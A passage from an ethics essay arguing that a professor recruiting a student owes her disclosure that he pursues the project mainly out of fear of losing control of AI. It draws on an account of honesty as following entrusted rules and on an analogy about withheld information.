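The supervisor may also owe his student the information even if she hasn't asked. His fear could affect her degree if, for instance, he would drop the project once it seemed useless against dangerous systems, or if the funding comes from a donor who expects work on catastrophic risks. Philosophers Nathan Howard and Nick Laskowski argue that acting honestly means "pursuing an activity according to rules you're entrusted to follow", as University of Maryland's *Nick in Political Philosophy* (2026) summarises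 their paper. On that view, a supervisor can be dishonest without lying, because students trust him, unlike a stranger at a conference, to disclose whatever could seriously affect their work.

It isn't enough for him to think she would be glad to have done the project anyway. *Let the lie come into the world, even dominate the world* explains why with an example. If you rob a bank, give the money to a friend and say you won it at poker, you may well have helped him get what he wants, but you have also kept him from refusing the money, as he might have done if he had known. In the same way, a student who hears only about hospitals can't decide against building her career around a danger she thinks is imaginary.

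The professor can test his motive by asking whether he would mind if the recruit read about his views on his website the night before she accepted. He wouldn't mind if he had left them out only to save time. If he left them out because she might say no, he is trying to get her agreement by withholding something that might change her answer. He can still open with the science, provided he tells her before she accepts that he works on it mainly because he fears losing control of AI, and that she can do the project well without sharing that fear.
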